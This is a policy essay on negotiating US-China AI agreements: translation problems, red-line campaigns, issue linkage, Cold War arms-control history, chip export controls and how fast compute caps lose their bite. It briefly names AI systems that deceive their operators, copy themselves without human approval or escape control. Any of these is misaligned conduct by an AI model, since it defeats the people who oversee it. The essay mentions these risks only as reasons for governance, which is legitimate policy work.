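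A treaty clause might oblige both governments to report any serious AI *anquan* incident, using a Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security". That might cover a model that deceives its operators, the theft of a model's weights, or a chatbot that spreads political material the Communist Party regards as a threat to the state. Washington would want the clause to cover the first and would almost certainly refuse to include the third. Negotiators can solve this by listing the kinds of incident covered, and they can also use more exact Chinese compounds, such as those for cybersecurity and national security. But a list would expose the disagreement, and officials who want a quick success may prefer the vague word.

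### The campaign for red lines

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should allow, and to back the agreement with robust enforcement. The organisers left governments to choose and define the lines, but suggested examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, AI help in making weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without human approval. Less than a month before the deadline, the United States and China had no such agreement.

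The organisers wanted red lines on AI behaviour, such as a ban on self-copying models. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. His negotiating red line concerned who would govern AI, and he said nothing in favour of self-copying models. Campaigners would misread the speech if they took it only as hostility to safety, because an administration that refuses a UN body might still accept the same ban in an agreement with Beijing.

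The call probably attracted signatures more easily because it left the definitions open. Almost everyone opposes AI systems that copy themselves without permission, but governments wouldn't know whether they agreed on a rule until they settled what counts as human approval. For example, a cloud company's software may automatically start more copies of a model when customers need them, under a general permission that an engineer gave months ago. If that doesn't count as approval, the rule forbids a normal business practice, but if it does, a developer could give an equally general permission to a model that then spreads much further than anyone expected.

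### Unofficial talks and shared glossaries

Former officials and scholars can discuss such questions more freely because nobody treats their remarks as a government's offer. Diplomats call these discussions Track II, or Track 1.5 if serving officials also attend. A participant can ask what Beijing would think of six inspections without offering them. Governments can thus test ideas that would look like concessions if an ambassador raised them.

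Official talks have not done this well so far. The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in May 2024, ended with separate statements and no major agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as "setting up the table". aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the two years that followed a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

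Unofficial contacts continued. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In October 2025, former officials and experts from China and the United States spent four days in Beijing discussing technology questions, including semiconductors, and produced a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Another series of talks, which includes people from Chinese government agencies, had AI on its agenda in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

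These meetings show that informed Chinese and American participants can agree on wording, but it's harder to show that the meetings changed policy. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run talks on AI and security since 2019, and participants were discussing AI and nuclear weapons well before Biden and Xi made their statement. Those discussions may have made the statement easier to reach. But officials in both countries had their own reasons to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, and the order of events does not prove influence. Unofficial delegates may also be more cooperative than their governments, so an American who mistook the Chinese delegates' views for Beijing's reservation point could repeat Khrushchev's mistake.

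Glossaries are a more modest product of such work. In 2008 American and Chinese scientists published a two-way glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published another, prepared by a working group that China led. The Brookings and Tsinghua participants have also worked through AI terms in both languages. A glossary can prevent a misunderstanding like the one over "a small number" and give translators a record of what the parties meant, but it can't make a government accept a definition that would cover its own weapons or companies.

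For some terms, a shared test would work better than a written definition. Bessent expects the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could argue for months about when a model's hacking ability becomes "dangerous". If both countries had run the same test, they could instead discuss whether a model counts as dangerous once it breaks into a particular simulated network without help. They might still choose different thresholds, but each would know which threshold the other was refusing to accept.

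## Issue linkage

Issue linkage occurs when a government makes a deal on AI depend on a different dispute. It may prevent two governments from agreeing even when they understand each other's positions on AI perfectly. It takes three main forms.

| Form | What a government does | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Trade of concessions | Gives way on one issue in return for something on another | Loosening chip export controls in return for inspections of data centres |
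| Precondition | Refuses to discuss one issue until the other side changes its conduct on another | Refusing AI talks until the United States stops selling arms to Taiwan |
| Punishment | Withdraws cooperation on one issue because of conduct on another | Shutting down an AI incident channel after new tariffs |

Preconditions and punishments often overlap. A government that walks out of talks over an arms sale is both punishing the other side for the sale and setting a condition for coming back.

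### How an extra issue can make or break a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known attempts at linkage, governments seemed to be using their power in one area to get their way in others. President Richard Nixon did this when he tied the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945, to limits on Japanese textile exports. But Tollison and Willett also borrowed from trade economics the idea that two countries that value things differently can both gain from a swap.

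Suppose that data centre inspections would make country A 4 units better off and country B 1 unit worse off, while looser chip controls would make A 1 unit worse off and B 3 units better off.

| What is on the table | A's gain | B's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | +4 | −1 | B refuses |
| Looser chip controls alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Both | +3 | +2 | Deal |
| Both, plus a territorial settlement | −2 | −3 | Both refuse |

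Neither measure can pass alone, but together they leave both countries better off. The last row adds an old territorial dispute that each government could settle only by giving up something it values at 5 units. Adding the dispute destroys a deal both governments wanted, and they can rescue the deal by dropping the dispute from the negotiations.

Sebenius (1983) generalised this point in *Negotiation arithmetic*. Adding or removing issues or countries can create, widen, shrink or destroy a bargaining range, or simply let the stronger side take more. Sebenius warned that such moves also bring unexpected complications and require more information. In the example, each government now has to guess the other's limits on three subjects and can bluff on all of them.

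Linking punishments across agreements can help or hurt cooperation. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) analyses such links with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating today but may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose a government would gain 2 units by breaking a trade truce but lose 7 in future trade, so it keeps the truce. It would gain 6 by breaking an AI limit and lose only 4, so it would break the limit. If its rival credibly threatens to end both agreements after any violation, the government would gain 8 by breaking both but lose 11, so it keeps both. But if a technical breakthrough raises the gain from breaking the AI limit to 10, the government would gain 12 by breaking both and still lose 11, so it breaks both, including the truce it would have kept without the link.

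### Do offers of trade help governments agree?

Before 2012, the evidence that linkage helps consisted mostly of a few case studies. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) tested the claim on European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Poast collected original data on failed alliance talks, which treaty databases leave out, and combined them with an existing database of concluded alliances. Poast then used a technique called matching to compare talks that included an offer of trade concessions with otherwise similar talks that did not.

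Poast's earlier dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, found that offers of trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points over the same years. It also examines buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than those in other alliances, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically.

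This is better evidence than a collection of successful treaties, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. Countries forming an alliance want each other to be strong, whereas rivals negotiating a limit want each other to be weaker. Matching also accounts only for differences recorded in the data, and a government may have offered trade concessions mainly when it sensed a deal was close. The study tested offers, the friendliest kind of linkage, so it provides no reason to think that preconditions or threats work.

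Linkage may also help overcome domestic resistance. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that a wider package can do this because it raises the stakes of the negotiation. Davis tested this on farm trade, one of the hardest sectors to open. An AI agreement that included Chinese purchases of American soybeans might similarly win support from farm-state senators who had no interest in AI.

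### Reykjavik, 1986

The best-known case of linkage causing arms talks to collapse began with an agreement to negotiate several issues together. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. That November the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles as American missiles arrived in Europe. In January 1985 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to start talks again, on condition that negotiators would consider long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons together.

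For long-range weapons, the connection with missile defence was real. A defence that can stop 1,000 warheads hardly matters against an attack with 10,000, because 9,000 still get through. If a treaty has cut the attacker's force to 1,500, the same defence stops two-thirds of it. If the Soviet Union had agreed to deep cuts while the United States remained free to build defences, it could have lost its ability to retaliate.

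Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped a long-standing Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. In return, he wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and to test space-based defences only in laboratories.

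The two delegations' experts worked through the night and agreed to limit each country to 6,000 long-range warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The next morning the leaders agreed to a limit of 100 intermediate-range warheads each, with none in Europe. By the afternoon they were discussing whether to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years.

Reagan and Gorbachev then disagreed over whether SDI tests should be confined to the laboratory. Reagan would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but he read it as permitting tests outside laboratories, and he had told Americans that he would not give up SDI. He offered to share the finished defence with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the United States would not even share equipment for dairies, and said he could not go home having agreed to let the Americans test weapons in space. Reagan asked whether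 they were going to lose everything over one word, "laboratory", and Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle. Because Gorbachev had offered his proposals as a single package, the meeting ended without agreement even on the parts that both men had accepted.

Over the winter, some Soviet advisers argued for negotiating the parts of the package separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, said publicly that the Soviet Union could counter a space-based defence cheaply and need not hold up missile cuts because of it. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum recommending a separate agreement. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December.

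The treaty went further than the terms discussed in Reykjavik, eliminating every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed zero intermediate-range missiles in November 1981. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded him to do so partly because Congress would more readily fund new weapons for a government that seemed to be pursuing arms control. Gorbachev's acceptance six years later was a surprise.

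There is a strong case that linkage to missile defence blocked a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev had been close to agreement on these missiles in October 1986, and they signed a treaty less than ten months after Gorbachev dropped the link. By contrast, the Soviet Union kept tying long-range weapons to missile defence until September 1989, and the two countries did not sign a treaty on them until July 1991. Other obstacles to the intermediate-range treaty also fell in 1987, including Soviet resistance to inspections, so dropping the link does not fully explain the agreement.

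But linkage had also brought the Soviet Union back to the table in 1985. Worry about SDI gave Gorbachev a reason to offer large cuts, and he could not easily take back his concession on British and French weapons once he had made it. Linkage seems to have helped produce the offers and then prevented the leaders from accepting them. The summit collapsed over a space-based defence that the United States never built. Gorbachev could separate intermediate-range missiles from SDI without much military disadvantage, because a defence against long-range attack barely affected them.

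Removing issues has helped other talks succeed. *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (Sokov, 2025) describes negotiations on armies in central Europe that began in the 1970s and stayed deadlocked for years. In the 1980s the governments wrote a new mandate that dropped the old disputes, and the talks that followed produced a treaty in 1990.

### Refusals to talk over Ukraine and Taiwan

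A precondition can prevent a negotiation from starting. American and Russian working groups on arms control made modest progress in December 2021 and January 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, the United States decided not to resume the talks, although Russia said it was ready to continue. The United States reversed its position in 2023, but by then Russia was refusing. In January 2024, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov rejected an American proposal for nuclear talks, saying that Russia could not discuss arms control while the West supported Ukraine against it.

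In July 2024, China also suspended discussion of a further round of arms control talks with the United States, after a rare round in November 2023. Its foreign ministry said this was because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

Such a condition may be the real obstacle or only an excuse. One clue is whether the government drops the condition when it wants something. Russia did so during the war, when President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits. The war had made talks unattractive to Moscow without ruling out all cooperation.

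China had other reasons to avoid negotiating. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less motive to accept limits because it has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Ending arms sales to Taiwan might have brought Chinese officials back to the talks without making them any more willing to accept a cap. Beijing probably objected sincerely to the sales, but suspending talks it did not much want also let it protest while giving up little.

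Many diplomats would prefer to keep arms control separate from other disputes, but Sokov thinks this is hardly feasible unless the governments decide to keep negotiating through a crisis. In Sokov's view, the 1972 agreements, concluded during the Vietnam War, are not a true exception. Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow in general, so he limited the damage the war could do to the whole relationship rather than isolating arms control from it.

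In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention the war in Ukraine. The declaration set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said that it had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Leaving out the war, the hardest dispute, made it easier to agree on a text, but it could not make the three leaders want limits.

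### What shared the table with AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in 2026 largely as one item in a trade negotiation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China. Before the September meetings in New York, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agenda would cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. According to China Daily, China also described the AI discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

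| Subject | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tariffs | A truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 |
| Farm goods | Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers |
| Rare earths | China had suspended some of its export controls as part of the truce |
| AI chips | The United States had just tightened its export controls |
| Taiwan | Xi raised it with Trump in Shenzhen |
| AI risks | The two governments were setting up a dialogue and an incident channel |

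The truce was itself a trade of concessions across issues. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Trump agreed in 2025 to lower tariffs, and in return China agreed to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying soybeans and pause its controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many factories need. By then, each side had shown that it could hurt the other. The United States has blocked sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and when China began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe.

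Washington nevertheless tried to keep chips out of the AI talks. After the September meetings, where officials discussed AI risks alongside soybeans and tariffs, Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had been excluded. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) describes these controls as what Beijing "has most consistently wanted reopened".

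On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would need American licences to import advanced chips, and data centres would need licences to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent's Treasury, which was also leading the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

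The rule's timing may have been a bargaining move, since Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi. Domestic pressure could also explain it, as the Commerce Department faced reports that it had let smugglers take Nvidia chips to China and had failed to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad. China condemned the rule as "typical economic coercion" (PTI, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026) and complained that it went against understandings between the two countries.

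The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant interviewed by Ng, thought the two governments might prefer farm trade because it was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could build some trust. A deal on crops would also help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in the midterm elections. But starting with the easy subjects is risky, because once the governments have traded concessions on soybeans for concessions on tariffs, they have less left to offer for a concession on AI.

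### Chips in exchange for safety commitments?

Advanced chips seem the obvious thing to offer China in exchange for limits on its AI. China wants them, and the United States and its partners control much of the supply. An agreement that slowed AI development could also set back the leader and the follower by different amounts, and chips could make up the difference. The United States could release them in instalments, each conditional on China's compliance.

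However, linkage works only for some payoffs. In the table below, a Chinese safety commitment is again worth 4 units to the United States and leaves China 1 unit worse off, while the value of the chips varies.

| What the United States offers | Cost to the United States | Value to China | Total for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chips that leave the American lead intact | 1 | 3 | +3 and +2 | Deal |
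| Older chips that China could replace | 1 | 0.5 | +3 and −0.5 | China refuses |
| The best chips, which could end the American lead | 6 | 6 | −2 and +5 | The United States refuses |

Events in 2026 resembled the second row. The Trump administration allowed limited sales of some AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, but China was restricting purchases of American chips to help its own industry. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that licensed chips were still not reaching China in September. *미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의* (정, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Trump had held out a hand and China had not taken it. Lutnick saw no further need for the offer. China may still have wanted better chips, or the equipment to make its own, but those are the concessions Washington is least willing to make.

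Trading chips for safety commitments would also be risky for the United States, because China could abandon its commitments after receiving chips that the United States can't take back. Renting China computing power from data centres outside the country would reduce this risk, because the operators could cut off access after a violation. The licences that Washington introduced in November could in principle serve this purpose, if officials were willing to grant some of them.

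The United States may not be willing to trade away its chip controls in a deal with China. Perkovich notes that governments often build weapons to gain leverage in arms control, but officials, legislators and companies then protect those weapons from being traded away. Chip controls could gain defenders in the same way. Many American officials value them because they slow China down, whatever China might promise in return.

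The argument for keeping AI safety separate is that some measures, such as warnings about an escaped model, help both countries without any concessions in return. If Washington offered chips in exchange for such warnings, Beijing would have a reason to withhold them until it received the chips. Linkage would also mean that any dispute over chips could disrupt the channel for sharing warnings. The separation held in November, when, despite the new controls, the two presidents reached what Bessent described as an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

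Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes works only while both governments are willing to do so. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military exchanges and suspended talks with the United States on climate change, a danger both countries share. The climate talks resumed about three months later. An arms sale to Taiwan could interrupt an AI channel in the same way, and a few months is a long time during an AI emergency. The two governments could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance that technical staff will keep responding to messages on the channel even when ministers suspend other contacts.

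Whether to link issues also depends on what the AI agreement would limit. Officials can exchange incident warnings without discussing export controls, but it would be much harder to keep the controls out of talks on a compute cap, because a cap restricts what each country may do with its chips while the controls restrict how many chips China can get. If China lacks the hardware to reach the cap, the cap would bind only the United States, yet China would be asked to admit inspectors and would get no relief from its existing constraints. If China expects to reach the cap soon with its own chips, it will ask why the controls should continue. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to raise chip controls in any talks on a cap, much as Soviet negotiators did to raise missile defence in talks on long-range weapons.

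## Technology that changes faster than talks proceed

Developers will keep improving AI while officials negotiate a compute cap or a trade of chips for inspections. Rapid change can defeat a treaty in three ways. Governments may deploy a weapon before they agree to ban it, so the ban would take away something they already own. The treaty's unit of measurement may stop tracking the danger, as when a treaty counts missiles and engineers fit several warheads on each one. Or governments may put off a deal because they expect to bargain from a stronger position later.

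Expected change can delay the start of talks. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze both countries' long-range nuclear forces because the freeze would have kept it behind. Kieninger recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to start talks in 1967, without success. Soviet leaders were building missiles quickly and wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up.

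Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty today would be worth 4 units to the country that is behind. It expects to catch up in two years and then get a treaty worth 9, minus 3 for the race in the meantime. Waiting is worth 6, so it waits. The leading country can reason the same way if it expects a breakthrough. Both may then wait, although they can't both gain on each other.

### How long treaties take

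| Treaty | First formal talks | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 6.6 | Never |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| INF Treaty | October 1980 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| START I | June 1982 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
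| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 2.7 | Not yet |
| New START | May 2009 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

These figures include long breaks, such as the one after the Soviet walkout from the intermediate-range talks in 1983, so they do not measure how fast diplomats can work. The two quickest negotiations also started from earlier agreements. New START's negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I, and the Montreal Protocol built on a general convention that governments had signed in 1985. A first treaty limiting AI would have no such agreement to build on. SALT I, the first agreement between the superpowers to limit long-range nuclear weapons, is a better comparison, and a fairly optimistic one.

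### The missiles that escaped SALT I

SALT I also shows how a technology can advance during arms talks. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Air Force first flew the Minuteman III, a missile built to carry MIRVs, on 16 August 1968, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, which ended plans for arms talks that autumn. President Richard Nixon's administration did not open talks until November 1969.

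The delay mattered because a ban on MIRVs was easiest to check before testing finished. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a design had passed its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both countries to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no missile defences and no additional launchers, but Nixon forbade him to propose it.

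In March 1970 the White House ordered officials to prepare four options for the talks. Only one banned MIRVs, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* records. Meanwhile, the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution urging a halt to new strategic weapons. When negotiators met in Vienna in April, each side offered a partial ban on MIRVs.

| Activity | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
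|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

Each country's proposal protected its own position. The United States had nearly finished testing MIRVs, so under its own plan it could have built and stored them, while the Soviet Union could never have tested any. Under the Soviet plan, Soviet engineers could have caught up through testing while the Americans closed their production line, and neither side could have inspected the other's factories.

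The United States finished its tests that summer and began deploying the Minuteman III in 1970, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*. SALT I, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads, even though launcher counts no longer showed which side was stronger. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union far more launchers, but Alexander Haig, a White House official, wrote to Ronald Reagan in June that America's 1,710 missiles gave it about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones.

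Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. That advantage was short-lived, as the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

### Speed or unwillingness?

Kieninger's account, drawn from American records, mostly blames Washington's unwillingness to ban MIRVs. Nixon privately called them the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kissinger demanded inspectors in the April proposal because he expected Moscow to refuse them. An official advisory committee under John McCloy had told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon also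 concludes that officials in both capitals wanted freedom of action and arranged their offers to avoid a ban.

The Nixon administration's *Special SALT Brief* (1972) instead blames the Soviet counterproposal and presents the American one as a ban on the activities that were easiest to verify. Flight tests did fit that description, but the brief leaves out why Kissinger had added the inspections. Kissinger later gave three reasons for going ahead with MIRVs in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*: they were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, American officials doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American missiles, and Moscow had ignored hints that it should raise a ban.

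Kissinger has a point about Moscow. Soviet delegates did not bring up MIRVs in the first round of talks, and their later proposal kept their right to test. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, also doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then won Soviet agreement. Washington never made a sincere offer, so nobody can know how Moscow would have answered one.

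Nixon had about a year and a half between taking office and the end of American MIRV testing. That was long enough to agree on a halt to flight tests if both governments had wanted one, since a halt needs only a short text. Officials who opposed a ban only had to delay. McCloy warned in June 1970 that the two countries probably couldn't negotiate a ban later if they left it out of the package. In 1973 Kissinger was still offering Nixon options for limiting MIRVs, including a freeze that would have left the Soviet Union with none. At Vladivostok in 1974 the superpowers settled for a ceiling on missiles with MIRVs instead of a ban.

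### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they understand the harm, industries and armies depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

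A small calculation shows why governments tend to wait. Suppose a limit would cost a government 4 units and save it 10 if the technology proves dangerous, which it considers as likely as not. Signing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If the government waits a year for better evidence, it can sign only if the danger is real, which is worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. But there is a chance *r* that the technology will by then be too entrenched to limit, so waiting is worth 3(1 − *r*). Waiting is the better choice unless *r* is above two-thirds. (This ignores any harm during the year.)

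MIRVs fit only half of the dilemma, because they became entrenched even though officials had foreseen the likely consequences. In 1969 the American arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. An official calculated that 400 such missiles could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at American silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" a few years earlier. Krepon does not accept this, because everyone involved in the decision had known the likely consequences.

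Other treaties contradict the dilemma more directly. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had stationed them there, and blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had adopted them. They have also removed well-established technologies. Under the INF Treaty, they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and the Montreal Protocol ended most production of chemicals that manufacturers had put in refrigerators and spray cans for decades.

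A weapon's usefulness may matter more than its age. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from past cases that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This suggests a treaty on frontier AI will be hard to reach, however early talks start, because Washington and Beijing both value the technology highly.

Governments' priorities can change during talks too. Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that this makes a preventive AI treaty nearly impossible. Talks might begin with deepfakes and jobs and end with military power, and by then leaders would have little reason to respect the early compromises. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which started as a technical law and almost failed once AI became a prominent political issue. Leicht recommends preparing short,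 narrow proposals that leaders can take up in a crisis.

The EU AI Act survived a major change in the technology during negotiations. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Negotiators who still want a law can rewrite the draft when the technology changes.

### What a fixed compute cap would allow

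Suppose the United States and China begin negotiating a compute cap and sign it two and a half years later, as with SALT I, without changing the number they first discussed. Developers will meanwhile have found ways to get the same results from less computation. If this algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap will be worth *g*ᵗ times as much as it was at the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated *g* at about 6. The cap would then allow the equivalent of

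6^2.5 ≈ 88

times the original training effort.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a threefold improvement each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. These estimates cover different tasks and methods, so they don't establish by themselves that progress has sped up.

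| Efficiency gain per year | After 0.9 years (New START) | After 2.5 years (SALT I) | After 4.8 years (Partial Test Ban Treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 13 times |
| 3-fold | 2.7 times | 16 times | 195 times |
| 6-fold | 5 times | 88 times | 5,400 times |

Cheaper hardware would let more developers afford to train models with the same abilities, though it would not loosen the cap. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, that would cut the cost of training a model of given ability about 170-fold in two and a half years.

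The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that new methods work as well under the cap as they do in larger runs, and that the treaty doesn't slow research. The last assumption is plausible for a cap on single training runs, since researchers could keep testing ideas in smaller ones. It is doubtful, though, that the rate will stay constant. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most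 of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

A compute threshold can quickly go out of date. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level meant to catch models more powerful than any then available. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The cap that countries A and B bargained over earlier, between 2 and 6 times 10²⁶, would not have restricted any of those models.

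Within a day, people were debating what this meant for treaties. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and added that the figure included training after the first stage. One commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A cap might therefore still restrict the strongest models, at least for a while.

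Change can also be measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, it will double about 6.7 times in two years (24 ÷ 3.6), roughly a hundredfold increase. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so in two years the limit would be about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. Talks that began when AI was a capable assistant could end when it can complete whole projects.

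*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. Even a 10% change in either direction would put two years' growth between about 67-fold and 170-fold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious problem. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests, and that at OpenAI the length grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Negotiators should therefore treat the hundredfold figure as a projection of test results rather than of practical usefulness.

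### Choosing a better unit

The effectiveness of a compute cap also depends on the stage at which developers use computation. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had built rules around pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already improving models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, and a limit on training does not count that computation.

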